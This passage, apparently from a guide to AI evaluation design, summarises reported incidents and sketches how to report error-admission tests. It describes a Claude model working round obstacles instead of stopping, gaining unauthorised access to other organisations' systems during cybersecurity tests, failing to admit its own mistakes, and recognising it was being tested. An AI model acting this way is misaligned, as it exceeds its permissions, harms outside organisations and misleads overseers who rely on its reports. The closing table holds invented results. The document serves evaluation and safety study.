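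These were ordinary situations. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, lists web searches, scientific analysis, form-filling and data collection among the tasks. In most cases the model could not finish the task as instructed and found a way round the obstacle when it should have stopped. Anthropic thinks that stating more clearly what the model was allowed to do might have prevented some of the failures, but points out that people give models unclear tasks every day. It switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could check its safeguards.

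An evaluator can use cases like these to correct the grid. For error admission, that would mean adding a fourth kind of instruction, one that leaves it unclear who should hear about problems. This raises the number of cells from 1,215 to 1,620 and the minimum number of scenarios from 15 to 20, which requires 6,000 runs.

Even a large search of past records can miss a case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth, from January, turned up only in August, in transcripts the scan had left out. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. In all four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration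 error had connected it to the real internet.

The company had disclosed the first three incidents in July. On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about model behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats pervasive misalignment, which appears in every context, separately from misalignment that appears only in some. It calls unknown severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists forms that are harder to find than expected among the limits of its analysis.

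### What to publish

The table below shows what to report for error admission, with invented results.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and software | Exact version, tools, and chat product or API |
| What counts as a failure | After seeing evidence of its mistake, the model says or implies that the work is right |
| Cells tested | 15 of 1,215, covering all 165 pairs and at most 300 of the 720 triples |
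| Runs | 4,500, or 300 per cell, plus 300 to retest the worst cell |
| Average failure rate | 27 of 4,500 (0.6%), for this mixture of cells only |
| Worst cell | Swahili, file, a hundred exchanges, other agents, a day's lost work, nothing about errors: 12 of 300 (4.0%), then 9 of 300 (3.0%) on retesting |
| Cells with no failures | 7, each with a failure rate probably below 1% |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | 1,800 of 4,500 runs (40%); effect on behaviour not measured |
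| Training coverage | 131 of 165 pairs, from the developer's own count; unchecked |
| Untested cells | 1,200, of which 212 appear in usage logs and make up 9% of logged conversations; full list attached |
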